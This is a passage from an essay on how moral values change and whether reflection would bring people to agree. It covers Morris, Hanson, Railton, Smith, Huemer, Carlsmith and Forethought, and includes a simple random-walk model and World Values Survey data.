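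Other critics doubt that energy explains a society's values. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, points out that trading cities such as Athens and Venice had fairly modern values long before fossil fuels. Morris says that trade gave them extra energy, but Ranalli thinks it is simpler to say that commerce rewards initiative and free thinking and lets people rise. Ranalli also denies that farming societies needed slavery, because if extra workers on a farm produce little, the owner has a reason to employ fewer people rather than capture more. Herding peoples, whom Morris leaves out, often conquered farmers and ruled them with a warrior code that the farmers did not share.

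Morris nevertheless forecasts that the values people now hold most dear will probably stop being useful fairly soon, and that people will abandon them, because energy use is changing again. He sees two likely futures, either a collapse that brings back older values or a leap to something post-human. Ranalli objects that nuclear and renewable power could replace fossil fuels without either happening, and that people might then go on working, trading and voting much as they do now and keep recognisably modern values.

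On Morris's account, selection favoured forced labour for thousands of years, so the next values could also be abhorrent, though his thesis does not imply that they will be.

### Hanson on wealth

Selection doesn't explain one of Morris's stories well. As a graduate student he went to Kenya determined not to behave like a colonial anthropologist with underpaid local staff. He and his companion found they couldn't manage alone, and they hired local women to cook and fetch water. Pitetti (2017), in a review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports that Morris took this as evidence for his theory, because he had come to accept hierarchy in a farming society. Pitetti replies that Kenya belongs to the same global economy as England, and that Morris had depended on poorly paid foreign labour at home too, where he couldn't see it. Even on Morris's reading, he was responding to his circumstances,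 and no group with better-adapted values had displaced him.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks something similar explains most moral change since industrialisation. Hanson (2015), in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, accepts that selection shaped the values of foragers and farmers. Foraging lasted for thousands of generations and farming for a few hundred, and both groups were so poor that a small disadvantage could destroy a community. Farming cultures repeatedly replaced one another through war and famine. But industrial society has lasted fewer than a dozen generations. Most of its members are too rich for a slight disadvantage to kill them, and its wars, though terrible, have been too small and rare to select strongly among cultures.

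Data from the World Values Survey, which has tracked opinions in many countries, also seem to support Hanson's view. Modern values have spread as the same people changed their minds, to a substantial extent because they became richer, and not through successful nations displacing others. Hanson infers that what people value depends on how rich they are. He guesses that rich people are returning to forager values outside work, as they are less influenced by the fear, religion and conformity that held farming societies together. The case for selection is stronger at work, because firms fail often and copy their rivals.

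Falling birth rates are also hard for Morris to explain, since having few children would not normally help a group take over the world. Morris replies that the full effects haven't appeared yet, and that rich people with few children might still win by becoming computer emulations that are copied many times. Hanson finds it hard to believe that small families are an adaptation for that outcome.

Wealth can't explain everything either. American acceptance of gay and lesbian relations has fallen since 2022, although the country has not become poor. A defender of Hanson's view could say that the view concerns longer trends.

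Hanson agrees with Morris that the next era's values will probably be very different, but for another reason. He expects an era of emulated human minds, which he calls ems. Anyone who needed another worker could copy one, so no labour shortage would keep wages up. Hanson expects wages to fall until they only just cover the cost of staying alive, which for an em is the cost of running its computer. Competition would be strong, and many ems would barely get by. They could also run much faster than human brains, so many generations of change might fit into a short time.

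Modern values could then fade because poverty would remove the condition that brought them out, and competition would eliminate many of the groups that kept them anyway. Hanson predicts a reversal of the changes that wealth produced. That presumably means more respect for rank and conformity and less concern for equality, which Saffin might find easier to approve of than the values of Boston in 2026.

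Morris's and Hanson's accounts differ most about a future in which people stay rich but stop burning fossil fuels. Morris expects new values if the new energy sources favor a different kind of society. If Hanson is right about wealth, people may keep their current values or move further in the same direction, at least until competition makes them poor again.

### Railton on discontent

Unlike accounts based on selection or wealth, Peter Railton's account gives a central role to the people whom a society treats badly. Railton defined a person's good through a fully informed adviser. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he called an arrangement rational from a social point of view to the degree that it meets his standard of rightness, which combines full information with equal concern for everyone's interests.

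When a society gives little weight to one group's interests, members of that group are more likely to become frustrated, whether or not they believe the rules are unjust. They may lose morale, stop respecting authority or riot. If they can organise, they and their allies press everyone else to give their interests more weight, both in decisions and in the norms children learn. The belief that the old rules were unjust may come late in this process, and the discontent helps explain why people come to hold it.

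Rebels don't need progressive ideas for this to work. Railton notes that long-suffering groups often act only when someone takes away a customary right, and then demand the old order back. This fits Morris's farmers, who wanted a king to honour the Old Deal. Such revolts could still leave behind rules that served the rebels better. Railton's other examples include movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining.

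Railton expects rules against attacking others, stealing and breaking promises to appear early and persist, because almost everyone can do these things and almost everyone suffers when others do. He expects norms on slavery, caste and the subordination of women to improve later and less reliably, because one side can do far more harm than the other. He also points out that moral concern has widened from the tribe towards the whole species, and that moral theories now usually appeal to human interests instead of cosmic order or codes of honour. But he calls his history "impossibly sketchy" and thinks other mechanisms often work in the opposite direction.

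Railton's account doesn't require groups to start with equal power. He cites research on colonial Mexican villages to show that people near the bottom of a very unequal society can still extract concessions. But they need some power, so he limits the long-run trend to groups "capable of some degree of mobilization". He also admits that plantation slavery in the Americas appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Adam had a strong interest in his own freedom, but he had Sewall's help in pressing it in court.

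The process seems to need much greater equality between groups to reach what Railton calls social rationality. Social rationality requires equal consideration, but a discontented group gets only as much consideration as it can force or persuade others to give. If landowners can do more damage than labourers, the process could stop at a bargain that still favours landowners. Railton accepts part of this. He says the dominant moral views are unlikely to be socially rational when large conflicts of interest coincide with large differences in power. He also concedes that the mechanism can exclude some groups from consideration while bringing others in.

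Children and future generations can't organise. Railton explains concern for them by saying that adults come to include other people's interests in their own, but he says little about how this happens. This missing explanation also matters for farm animals. They can resist individually but can't form a movement, so if people come to regard animal farming as an atrocity, it will be because humans took up the animals' cause.

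Post-human societies could remove the pressure entirely, since Forethought's willing digital servants would never feel discontent. Railton's mechanism could not reveal a mistake if their contentment hid unmet interests, though there may be no mistake if they really have everything that is good for them. We could not tell which is true from the absence of complaints, because the servants would not complain in either case. Hanson's ems raise a similar problem, because an employer could choose to copy only the workers who never complain.

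### Darwin's bees

Railton could take for granted that people harmed by a rule will tend to resent it, but Darwin considered what morality might be like in creatures with different feelings. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as a human's. Hunger and similar desires are brief, while the social instincts are always present. An animal that remembers following a brief desire against its social instincts will therefore be dissatisfied. Once the animals have language, the community's opinion of how each member should behave adds to this effect.

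Darwin thought that such consciences could approve of different things. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would, like worker bees, think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. A bee that spared her brother might feel guilty about it.

Darwin's wording suggests that upbringing would be enough, but his explanation relies on inheritance. Bees hate close relatives because natural selection favored an instinct that served the community. A human child who grew up in a hive would not acquire that instinct. So the example shows little about how a new economy could change people with ordinary human instincts. It is more relevant to post-human descendants, whose inherited or designed motives might differ from ours as much as a bee's do.

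The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a "superior bee" would look for a milder solution to the problem of population, meaning that a bee clever enough to have a conscience might also question what it demands. Darwin answered that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by practices such as killing infant girls, so he doubted that the bees would choose anything milder. His answer shows that intelligent beings don't always choose mild solutions, but further reflection could still have an effect, and many societies did later come to condemn infanticide.

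The writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that Darwin's theory reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin took this to mean that the bees' duty would harm individuals, and he replied that their instincts had developed for the good of the community. That explains why the bees would feel obliged to kill, but Cobbe could still ask whether benefiting a hive makes a practice right.

### Korsgaard's question

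The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that evolutionary accounts of morality tend to neglect this sort of question. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she calls the missing element *normative self-government*, the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to do it. Besides feeling uneasy after sparing her brother, a bee with this capacity could ask whether she really ought to kill him, and act on her answer.

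Korsgaard's reply in Morris's book, *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), relies on the difference between the values people hold and the values they ought to hold. Anyone who sincerely holds a value thinks they ought to hold it, so it isn't clear that people could keep their values while believing that these were only adaptations to a way of getting energy.

A farm labourer who thinks it is right to obey his lord obeys even when nobody is watching, which is partly why his belief is useful to his society. If he read Morris and concluded that his respect for lords exists only because it helps keep the granaries full, he might see no reason to obey when he could get away with disobeying. If everyone reasoned this way, respect for lords would no longer serve the function that Morris's theory says it does.

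This doesn't refute Morris's history, since most farmers never heard of the theory and could sincerely hold values without knowing their causes. But it does limit what people who believe the theory can learn from it. Morris can explain why his readers favour equality between men and women, but they still have to decide whether to keep favouring it. The fact that equality suits an industrial economy is a poor reason to give a woman carrying a heavy sack.

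A defender of Morris might reply that people can take something seriously while knowing that people invented it, as they do with money. But each person who accepts money usually gains by it. Morality sometimes requires people to give up a gain, and someone who regards it as merely a useful invention then has less reason to comply.

Morris thinks human values have a lasting core, such as a concern for fairness, which each age interprets differently. He told Wiblin and Harris that foragers think fairness means treating everyone the same, while farmers think it means treating people according to their differences. Ancient Egyptians took it as common sense that Pharaoh was a god, so treating him like anyone else would have seemed unfair to them. On this view, a person today can sincerely care about fairness while knowing that fossil fuels helped make equality look fair.

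This removes some of the difficulty, because people don't have to regard everything they value as temporary. But it leaves open which interpretation of fairness is correct, or whether any is. Morris mentions in the same interview that Aristotle, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, thought slavery natural, and that nearly every society accepted it for 5,000 years. He asks, "Are they all wrong?", and we can't answer that question from a history of energy use.

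### Explaining a view and justifying it

Explaining a moral view means saying what caused people to hold it, while justifying it means giving a good reason to hold it. Factory wages may explain why many people turned against slavery, but the suffering of slaves, or their equal claim to freedom, would justify doing so. A view can have both an explanation and a justification, or it can have a complete explanation and no justification, as may be true of the bees' duty to kill their brothers.

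According to Ranalli, Morris confuses these when he discusses John Rawls. Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in it. Morris argues that they would choose equality in an industrial society but hierarchy in a farming one, because hierarchy works better there. Ranalli replies that the kind of society most likely to survive need not be the kind a person would choose to join. Rome lasted for centuries, but many of its people were slaves. Someone who had to live in a farming society might prefer the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect, even if the Romans were bound to defeat them. Ranalli also objects that Morris can call the Taliban's values wrong only in the sense that they are out of date.

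The same distinction also counts against attempts to debunk modern values. Even if prosperity caused people to oppose slavery, they may still have good reasons to oppose it. Wealth also paid for the telescopes that revealed distant galaxies, and that gives us no reason to doubt that the galaxies exist.

Explaining how we came to hold a moral conviction can still give us reason to doubt it. Railton suggests asking whether the process that produced the conviction is a reliable way of discovering moral facts. If nothing that pushes norms towards social rationality played a significant role, he thinks we have grounds to question the conviction, however firmly we hold it. Saffin's belief that God wanted some men to be slaves does badly on this test, because it served slaveholders and the people it harmed had little chance to challenge it. Opposition to slavery does better, at least where slaves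 and their allies helped bring it about.

However, Railton's test depends on his own view of what morality is. He counts pressure from slaves as a source of moral knowledge because he assumes that slaves' interests matter as much as anyone else's. Saffin denied this, and he could have seen a slave's discontent as a sign that the slave was resisting providence.

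## Would reflection lead different people to the same morality?

Saffin held Adam in slavery and thought it right, while Adam went to court for his freedom. Suppose both men could reflect for as long as they liked, knowing all the facts and making no errors of reasoning. If they would end up agreeing, we can ask how much their shared morality would differ from ours. If they wouldn't, people who have reflected perfectly may still find one another's conclusions abhorrent.

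### Smith's argument for convergence

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would agree, at least in part. His argument, which Hubin (1999) examines in *Converging on values*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of that person would want them to do it.
2. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly.
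3. Deliberating correctly includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, much as someone seeking reflective equilibrium does with judgements.
4. Everyone who did all this would come to share at least some desires about how to act, whatever they had wanted at first.
5. So at least some reasons are the same for everyone.

Smith means step 4 to cover every conceivable rational being, because he thinks reason itself settles what a fully rational person wants. He also thinks that if step 4 were false, nobody would have any reasons of this kind.

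His evidence for step 4 is partly historical. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) reports Smith's observation that people already agree about a great deal, and that moral argument helped to end disputes over slavery and women's rights that once looked just as hard to resolve as today's. Many of the remaining disputes may come from ignorance or poor reasoning. Smith thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths that are far from obvious.

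Hubin accepts that learning facts can change even what people want for its own sake. Someone who loves dangerous sports might lose his desire to do them after learning how much they frighten his family. But the fact changes his desire only because he also cares about his family. Someone without that concern could learn the same fact and still want to do the sports.

The argument therefore depends mainly on step 3. That step might produce agreement between two people who want only their friends to flourish. If neither can find a relevant difference between friends and strangers, both may come to want everyone to flourish. But suppose one person wants others to flourish and another wants them to suffer and die, each for its own sake. Hubin sees no reason to think that making their desires more systematic would make those desires converge. Smith can't define correct deliberation as the kind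 that leads to kindness, since that would assume what he set out to show.

It isn't even clear why unified desires are better. Hubin imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. He could make his desires more unified by wanting all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake this would correct.

Reflection might also increase disagreement. Two people who differ slightly over income tax could think it through and end up as a radical egalitarian and a champion of laissez-faire. One person might also be able to revise their desires in several equally rational ways, just as many theories fit the same finite set of observations. Giovanni may be an example, since he could make his three convictions about the suit and the drowning child consistent by giving up any one of them.

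None of this proves that actual humans would disagree, although Hubin is pessimistic about them too. He argues that if they did agree, it might be because they start with similar desires and tend to want agreement with the people around them, rather than because they are rational. Such agreement would help someone who only wants to know what humans would come to think, but not Smith, who needs all rational beings to agree. It would offer much less assurance about descendants who no longer share human feelings.

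In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects part of his original argument, the book's account of how reason can criticise desires for things people want for their own sake. He now looks for a better account in the nature of agency. If such an account worked, it could support step 4, because every being that acts for reasons is an agent.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard devised an example that tests any such account. He imagined a version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula is ideally coherent, meaning that he knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and has no conflicting desires. Unlike the random killer, he has no other commitments that an argument about human rights could appeal to.

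Korsgaard argues that a being like this is inconsistent. On her view, anyone who acts for reasons must value their own capacity to choose ends, and must therefore value it in everyone else. If she is right, Caligula has overlooked one of his own commitments. A critic can reply that he might value his capacity to choose only because it is his, which would give him no reason to care about anyone else's.

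Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that value depends on what each of us already values, accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that an ideally coherent Caligula, if one existed, would have reason to torture people. She adds that he would be far stranger than any human tyrant. Real tyrants usually also want other things, such as loyalty or affection, and others can appeal to those desires when arguing with them.

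The example seems to show that some conceivable minds could disagree even if they were coherent and fully informed. It is weak evidence about whether Saffin and Adam would agree, because both were ordinary people who shared many desires. The example is more worrying when we consider post-human descendants, since somebody might design a mind with a single cruel aim.

### Huemer on the spread of liberal values

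Smith mentions the history of moral agreement only briefly, but Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, bases a case for moral realism on it. By "liberal" he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. As evidence, he notes that every country has now outlawed slavery. No country in 1800 was a real democracy by modern standards, and about half are today. Europe's annual murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3. In 1804 the sitting American vice president killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over an insult, which would be unthinkable now.

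Huemer denies that this could be a random walk. The changes fit together as parts of one outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. He then looks for an explanation that doesn't involve moral truth, and rejects the ones he finds:

- **Genetic change** is too slow. Open racism became unacceptable in the United States within decades, and no gene for racism disappeared in the 1960s.
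- **An inborn tendency to become liberal when rich and safe** would explain the speed, but aristocrats were rich and safe and oppressed everyone else.
- **Separate cultural causes** might explain each change, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had all pushed in the liberal direction at once.

He concludes that liberal values spread because they are correct. He thinks people have some ability to see moral truths, perhaps the same ability that lets them see mathematical ones, and that over time they have overcome the biases that interfered with it. Science followed a similar course. In one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but astronomers in Egypt and France now agree about how it formed.

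Huemer is right that a string of unrelated causes would be hard to believe. But Morris thinks many of the changes had a single cause, which is that industrial societies did better when they hired free workers and used everyone's talents. That would favour both the end of slavery and the rise of women, so it needn't be a coincidence that they happened together. It explains less well why people stopped torturing suspects. The point about aristocrats counts against the simplest version of Hanson's theory, though aristocrats, unlike modern office workers, had serfs to lose by becoming liberal.

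The trend is also less uniform than Huemer suggests. He finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Forethought points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals. Imprisonment has also grown enormously. A defender of Huemer could say that these are changes in practice rather than values, but people who thought animals mattered would presumably have resisted factory farming more.

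History might also seem to be heading towards the truth because recent history gave us the values we judge it by. Forethought illustrates this with an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand scattered along a beach at sunset and each sees the line of reflected light pointing straight at them. The origin of our values explains why the trend looks like progress to us, but not why so many societies moved the same way, which is the part of Huemer's argument that most needs an answer.

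### Agreement without reasons

Hassan argues that scientific agreement is evidence of truth partly because scientists share methods for settling disputes. People have no such shared method in ethics, so we need to know what made them agree before we can judge whether their agreement is evidence. Hassan calls a cause of agreement *arational* if it doesn't give people good reasons for the view they come to share.

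Even argument can lead people to agree without good reasons. A skilful speaker may win with a bad argument, and listeners may be afraid to stand out. In an experiment that M. A. Sherif published in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. They perceived very different movements when alone, but their judgements grew closer when they had to describe what they saw to a group. In politics, the losing side may also be too weak to object, as when a colonial government controls the schools and courts.

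Other causes of agreement don't involve argument. A football team has to agree on a shirt colour, though it hardly matters which, and groups may want shared moral rules for a similar reason. Rulers can also give people incentives to agree. Non-Muslims living under Islamic rule from the 7th century had to pay a special tax, which gave them a motive to convert, and their descendants could grow up as sincere believers. Scandinavian nobles had political and financial reasons to adopt Christianity.

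Huemer could say that such local causes don't explain a worldwide trend. Hassan replies that a broader history of moral feelings might explain it. Nietzsche, for example, thought that oppressed people resented their masters and came to value equality and compassion, which protect the weak. If oppression produces resentment everywhere, the same values could spread in many places without anyone discovering a moral truth.

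Hassan seems to go too far in saying that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines Huemer's argument. We don't give up the best explanation just because another is possible, and Nietzsche's history has little direct evidence. But Hassan is right that Smith and Huemer need to show that good arguments changed people's moral views. Sewall supports their case, since he attacked slavery in a society that permitted it, but Saffin counts against it because he read Sewall's arguments and published a reply.

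The cause of today's moral agreement also affects whether it will last. Forethought notes that Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after losing World War II, and that countries today have reasons to conform if they want trade and peace. If pressure like this produced much of the agreement, people's moral views may diverge again once the pressure stops.

### Agreement about means and unsettled details

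People also agree today because the same things are useful for many purposes. Suppose one person thinks only pleasure is good in itself and another thinks only the satisfaction of desires is. Both want to cure malaria, because sick people tend to have less pleasure and fewer satisfied desires. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in their Forethought essay that this kind of agreement will end. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the first person may want to turn lives into unbroken bliss with hardly any desires, which the second may see as a disaster.

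Even people who share a moral theory may come to disagree. Classical utilitarianism is the view that we should produce as much total happiness as possible. Two people who come to accept it still have to decide what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it and which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently. Forethought calls such unsettled details *free parameters*. The philosopher Derek Parfit remarked that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality. If so, examining these pleasures more closely may not reveal how to rank them.

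How strongly an experience attracts the person having it is an unreliable guide to how it should be ranked. People value sad films and exhausting exercise, and they can be strongly drawn to experiences they don't think are worthwhile. Someone who thinks value includes more than happiness must also decide questions such as how much pleasure a given amount of wisdom is worth, and whether the thousandth beautiful landscape is worth as much as the first.

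### The order in which arguments arrive

*Path dependence* means that where reflection ends depends on the order or manner in which information, arguments and experiences arrive. A perfect reasoner can avoid it with ordinary factual beliefs. Someone who learns $E_1$ and then $E_2$ should end up as confident in a hypothesis $H$ as someone who learns them in reverse, because the right confidence in both cases is $P(H \mid E_1, E_2)$. If moral reflection only meant gathering evidence, the order would not affect where a perfect reasoner ended up.

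But reflection can also change what a person counts as a good reason. Two copies of Giovanni could consider the same things in a different order and end up disagreeing. The first starts with the argument that physical nearness can't matter morally, and it convinces him. When he later considers how much of his life he would have to give up, he treats his reluctance as a temptation. The second starts by thinking for years about music, holidays and friendship, and comes to see them as part of any decent life. When he hears the argument about nearness, he assumes it has a hidden flaw. Neither can show that the other is wrong without using a standard the other rejects.

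An experience can change someone's values even when it gives them no reason to change. Carlsmith (2024) suggests in *An even deeper atheism* that reading a book, falling in love or even having indigestion might slightly but permanently alter a person's values.

A more careful Giovanni could go through the arguments again in a different order. Forethought expects that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, with different starting points and methods. If nearly all of them reached the same conclusion, he could stop worrying about the order. If the conclusions differed widely, he would know that the order mattered but would still have to choose among them.

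### A model of two people reflecting

Forethought models reflection as a partly random walk through a space of moral views. A simpler version of this model shows what it would take to keep people's views close together. In this version, a number represents each person's view, and each round of reflection adds a random step with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose two people start at the same point and take 100 independent steps each. The variance of each person's position is 100, so each typically ends up about 10 units from the start. The variances add, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200}\approx 14$. This standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 141 after 10,000 steps.

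Now suppose that each step also pulls both people 10% of the way towards a common centre $c$. If $x_t$ is a person's position after $t$ steps and $\varepsilon_t$ is the next random step, then

$$x_{t+1}=c+0.9\,(x_t-c)+\varepsilon_t.$$

If we subtract one person's equation from the other's, $c$ cancels and we are left with the gap between them. At each step, the gap shrinks by 10% and then changes by two new random amounts with a combined variance of 2. Its variance $v$ levels off when $v=0.81v+2$, so $v\approx 10.5$ and the standard deviation is about 3.2. The standard deviation is close to that after ten steps.

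Because $c$ cancels, the final distance between the two people doesn't depend on where the centre is. If it lies 50 units from where they began, they will still end up about 3 units apart, but both will hold a view that their earlier selves might find abhorrent. The table compares this pull with other kinds, using standard deviations as typical distances.

| What pulls them | Gap after 100 steps | Where they end up |
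|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 14 | Each about 10 units from the start, independently |
| A common centre 50 units away | About 3.2 | Both near the centre |
| Each other, 10% of the way to their midpoint | About 3.2 | Together, about 7 units from the start in either direction |
| Two centres 50 units apart | About 50 | Each near a different centre |

Two people who are drawn to each other stay just as close as two people who are drawn to a fixed point, so their agreement doesn't show whether there is a fixed point. We could find out by watching a second pair who never met the first. If there is a common fixed point, the second pair will end up there too. If people are only following each other, the two pairs will typically end up about 10 units apart.

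Huemer's argument would be better supported if many separate societies had each arrived at liberal values. That would be good evidence that they were converging on a common point, though industrial life could explain the convergence as easily as moral truth. But the societies of the last two centuries traded with, conquered and copied one another, so they are closer to one large group than to many independent cases.

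Several things could lead people to more similar moral views as they reflect. Learning the facts and making their beliefs consistent leads people towards the same beliefs about the world, but if Hubin is right, this has only a limited effect on their basic desires. Human nature could have a stronger effect, since nearly everyone dislikes pain and feels some sympathy. The need to live together also makes people's views more alike, as does the pressure that Railton describes, at least when the people harmed by a rule can resist. If there is a moral truth and reflection can detect it, it would lead all thinkers, human or not, towards the same views.

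Reflection could also push people apart. If each step of reflection moved them 2% further from the centre, a starting difference of 1 unit would grow to about 7 units after 100 steps, even with no random steps. Hubin's two taxpayers might diverge in this way.

### Whether moral truth or human nature would be enough

Moral truth and human nature seem the most promising of these, but Forethought doubts that either would be enough. This is the dilemma mentioned earlier, that either the moral truth is alien to us or there is no common truth. Forethought adds that people who learned an alien truth might not act on it.

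If moral truth is independent of people's attitudes, as realists think, it may not match what people already want. Some philosophers, called *internalists*, think that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. If they are right, people who suspect that the truth is unwelcome may avoid learning it, as someone might avoid a lecture on how much to give to charity. *Externalists* think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care. If they are right, everyone might learn the truth and carry on as before.

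Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after many years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. Your wiser self could try to explain their view, but you might be no more able to understand it than a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would be to understand online privacy.

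This side of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Realism doesn't imply that the moral truth is alien, and Huemer thinks the truth is roughly what most moral philosophers already believe. But it would be a little lucky if people had been badly wrong for thousands of years and had only just got everything important right. The lack of motivation might also be temporary. Most people who oppose slavery today grew up opposing it, and a view that doesn't motivate one generation could motivate its grandchildren, though someone in the first generation would still have to care enough to teach it.

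A more basic difficulty is that reflection can lead people to a truth only if something connects that truth to their thinking. There is a fact about how many hairs Saffin had on his head in 1701, for example, but people could reflect forever without agreeing on it. Huemer thinks intuition provides the connection to moral truths. Forethought considers another possibility, that goodness is a quality of experience we are directly aware of. Any creature that feels pleasure would then tend to believe pleasure is good. Forethought sees some merit in this idea but thinks nobody should be confident of it.

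If moral realism is false, reflection has very little to guide it. Carlsmith's *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* considers the suggestion that moral truth is whatever view a person's reflection ends in. Someone whose reflection led them to value making as many bricks as possible would then be right, as long as further reflection didn't change their mind. Subjectivists could rule this out by requiring a correct procedure for reflection, but they struggle to say which procedure is correct. Forethought thinks shared human preferences can't provide the missing guidance, so two people would be extremely unlikely to settle on the same best future from an astronomically large number of possibilities.

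How much this matters depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Forethought asks whether people would agree on a future that is nearly as good as possible, and believes only a narrow range of futures qualifies. Saffin and Adam need to agree on much less before Adam can go free. Carlsmith's plausible idealised selves also agree about not torturing cats, whatever else they disagree about. Ordinary human sympathy could produce this kind of rough agreement without any moral truth behind it.

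The argument from free parameters counts strongly against exact agreement among humans, but much less strongly against agreement that gross cruelty is wrong. The argument becomes stronger once people can redesign their own feelings. Two groups that edited their sympathy in different ways would move the centre that held them together, and might end up like the pair with two centres.

### Small differences under extreme optimisation

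A remaining gap of 3 units may be trivial or disastrous, depending on what people do with their values. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a single component could ruin the whole. For example, if our descendants kept every human value except the dislike of boredom, they might replay one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss. If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, these friends would destroy nearly everything Carlsmith values, even though they are as human as he is.

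The reasoning relies on a version of *Goodhart's law*, the idea that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it directly. Two sets of values can agree well over a small range of familiar options, but the option that scores highest on one of them across a vast range may score very badly on the other. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of San Francisco and Oakland and then separate towards opposite ends of the map. Giving to the poor is good under nearly every theory, but taken to extremes, one theory might lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and another to one filled with people singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes.

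Similar people can want very different outcomes if given unlimited power. Classical and negative utilitarians often read the same books and argue in the same way, but classical utilitarians would seek universal bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering, might prefer an empty universe. Classical utilitarians could then disagree among themselves over slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure.

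Writers on AI risk use *paperclipper* to mean an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips, a goal worthless to everyone else. Carlsmith asks whether most humans would be paperclippers to one another. Someone who took this reasoning to its limit would not trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves a year from now. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But he says that people who avoid the conclusion by assuming reflection would lead humans to the same values are relying on a convenient empirical claim they haven't defended.

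One objection is that people's values overlap. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that if sharing the world with people whose values differ from ours were so dangerous, population growth would be bad for us, and it doesn't seem to be. This is a fair point about everyday life, where people trade and obey the same laws, but it is less convincing about the case Carlsmith describes, in which one person has total control.

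Overlap would help even there if each person partly wanted other people to get what they want. Some readers told Forethought that they expected to feel this way after reflection. Forethought compares them to a six-year-old who is sure that a classmate will be their best friend forever, not realizing how much both of them will change. The comparison seems a little unfair, since a general wish for others to do well could survive changes that would end a particular friendship.

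Views that look similar may also be harder to combine than views that look different. Someone who values bliss and someone who values wisdom could both be pleased by a society of blissful, wise people. But because two worshippers of rival gods both think worship matters most, neither can be satisfied by a society devoted to the other's god.

Another objection is that many values are *satiable*, meaning that limited resources can satisfy them almost completely. A person who wants a long and happy life with friends might need only one pleasant town and not care what happens in other galaxies. If everyone were like this, large differences in values would do little harm, because there would be enough resources to satisfy everyone.

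The trouble is that people may also have values that are never satisfied, and great wealth would bring these out. Suppose someone spends $x$ on their own life and $y$ on a favourite cause, and values the result at

$$U(x,y)=100\ln x+y.$$

When someone already spends $x$ units on their own life, an extra unit spent there is worth $100/x$, while an extra unit for the cause is always worth 1. So they spend only on themselves until $x$ reaches 100, and give everything beyond that to the cause. Two people with different causes therefore spend their money the same way if they have 100 units each, but spend 99.99% of it differently if they have a million each. Forethought uses a function of this general form and warns that the cause need not be noble, since some people might want ever more shrines to themselves.

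Satiable values therefore make the future safer only if people don't also have strong insatiable ones, or if they can bargain over what is left. Carlsmith also questions the assumption that anyone will have total control. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws and rival powers stop anyone from remaking the world alone. He adds that a balance of power is not enough by itself. If every powerful being wanted either staples or drawing pins, the two groups might keep the peace with each other and still leave nothing for anyone else.

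## What surveys and experiments show about moral change

Many arguments about convergence depend on what happens when people get richer, hear new arguments or talk to people they disagree with. Researchers have observed some of this by asking people in dozens of countries the same questions over four decades, giving philosophers the same dilemmas in different orders, and bringing strangers together for a weekend to argue about politics.

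### Four decades of the World Values Survey

If wealth, trade and contact are leading societies towards one morality, national averages should be getting closer together. The World Values Survey can be used to check this. Between 1981 and 2022, it interviewed 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. It drew a new sample each time, so the data track countries rather than individuals.

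Countries' answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round of the survey. From the first round to the last, the spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. On the questions where answers diverged most, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. A few pairs of countries moved in opposite directions.

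| | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australians who call obedience important in children | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistanis who call obedience important in children | 32% | 49% |
| Canadians on homosexuality (0 = never justifiable, 1 = always) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| People in Hong Kong on homosexuality (same scale) | 0.29 | 0.44 |

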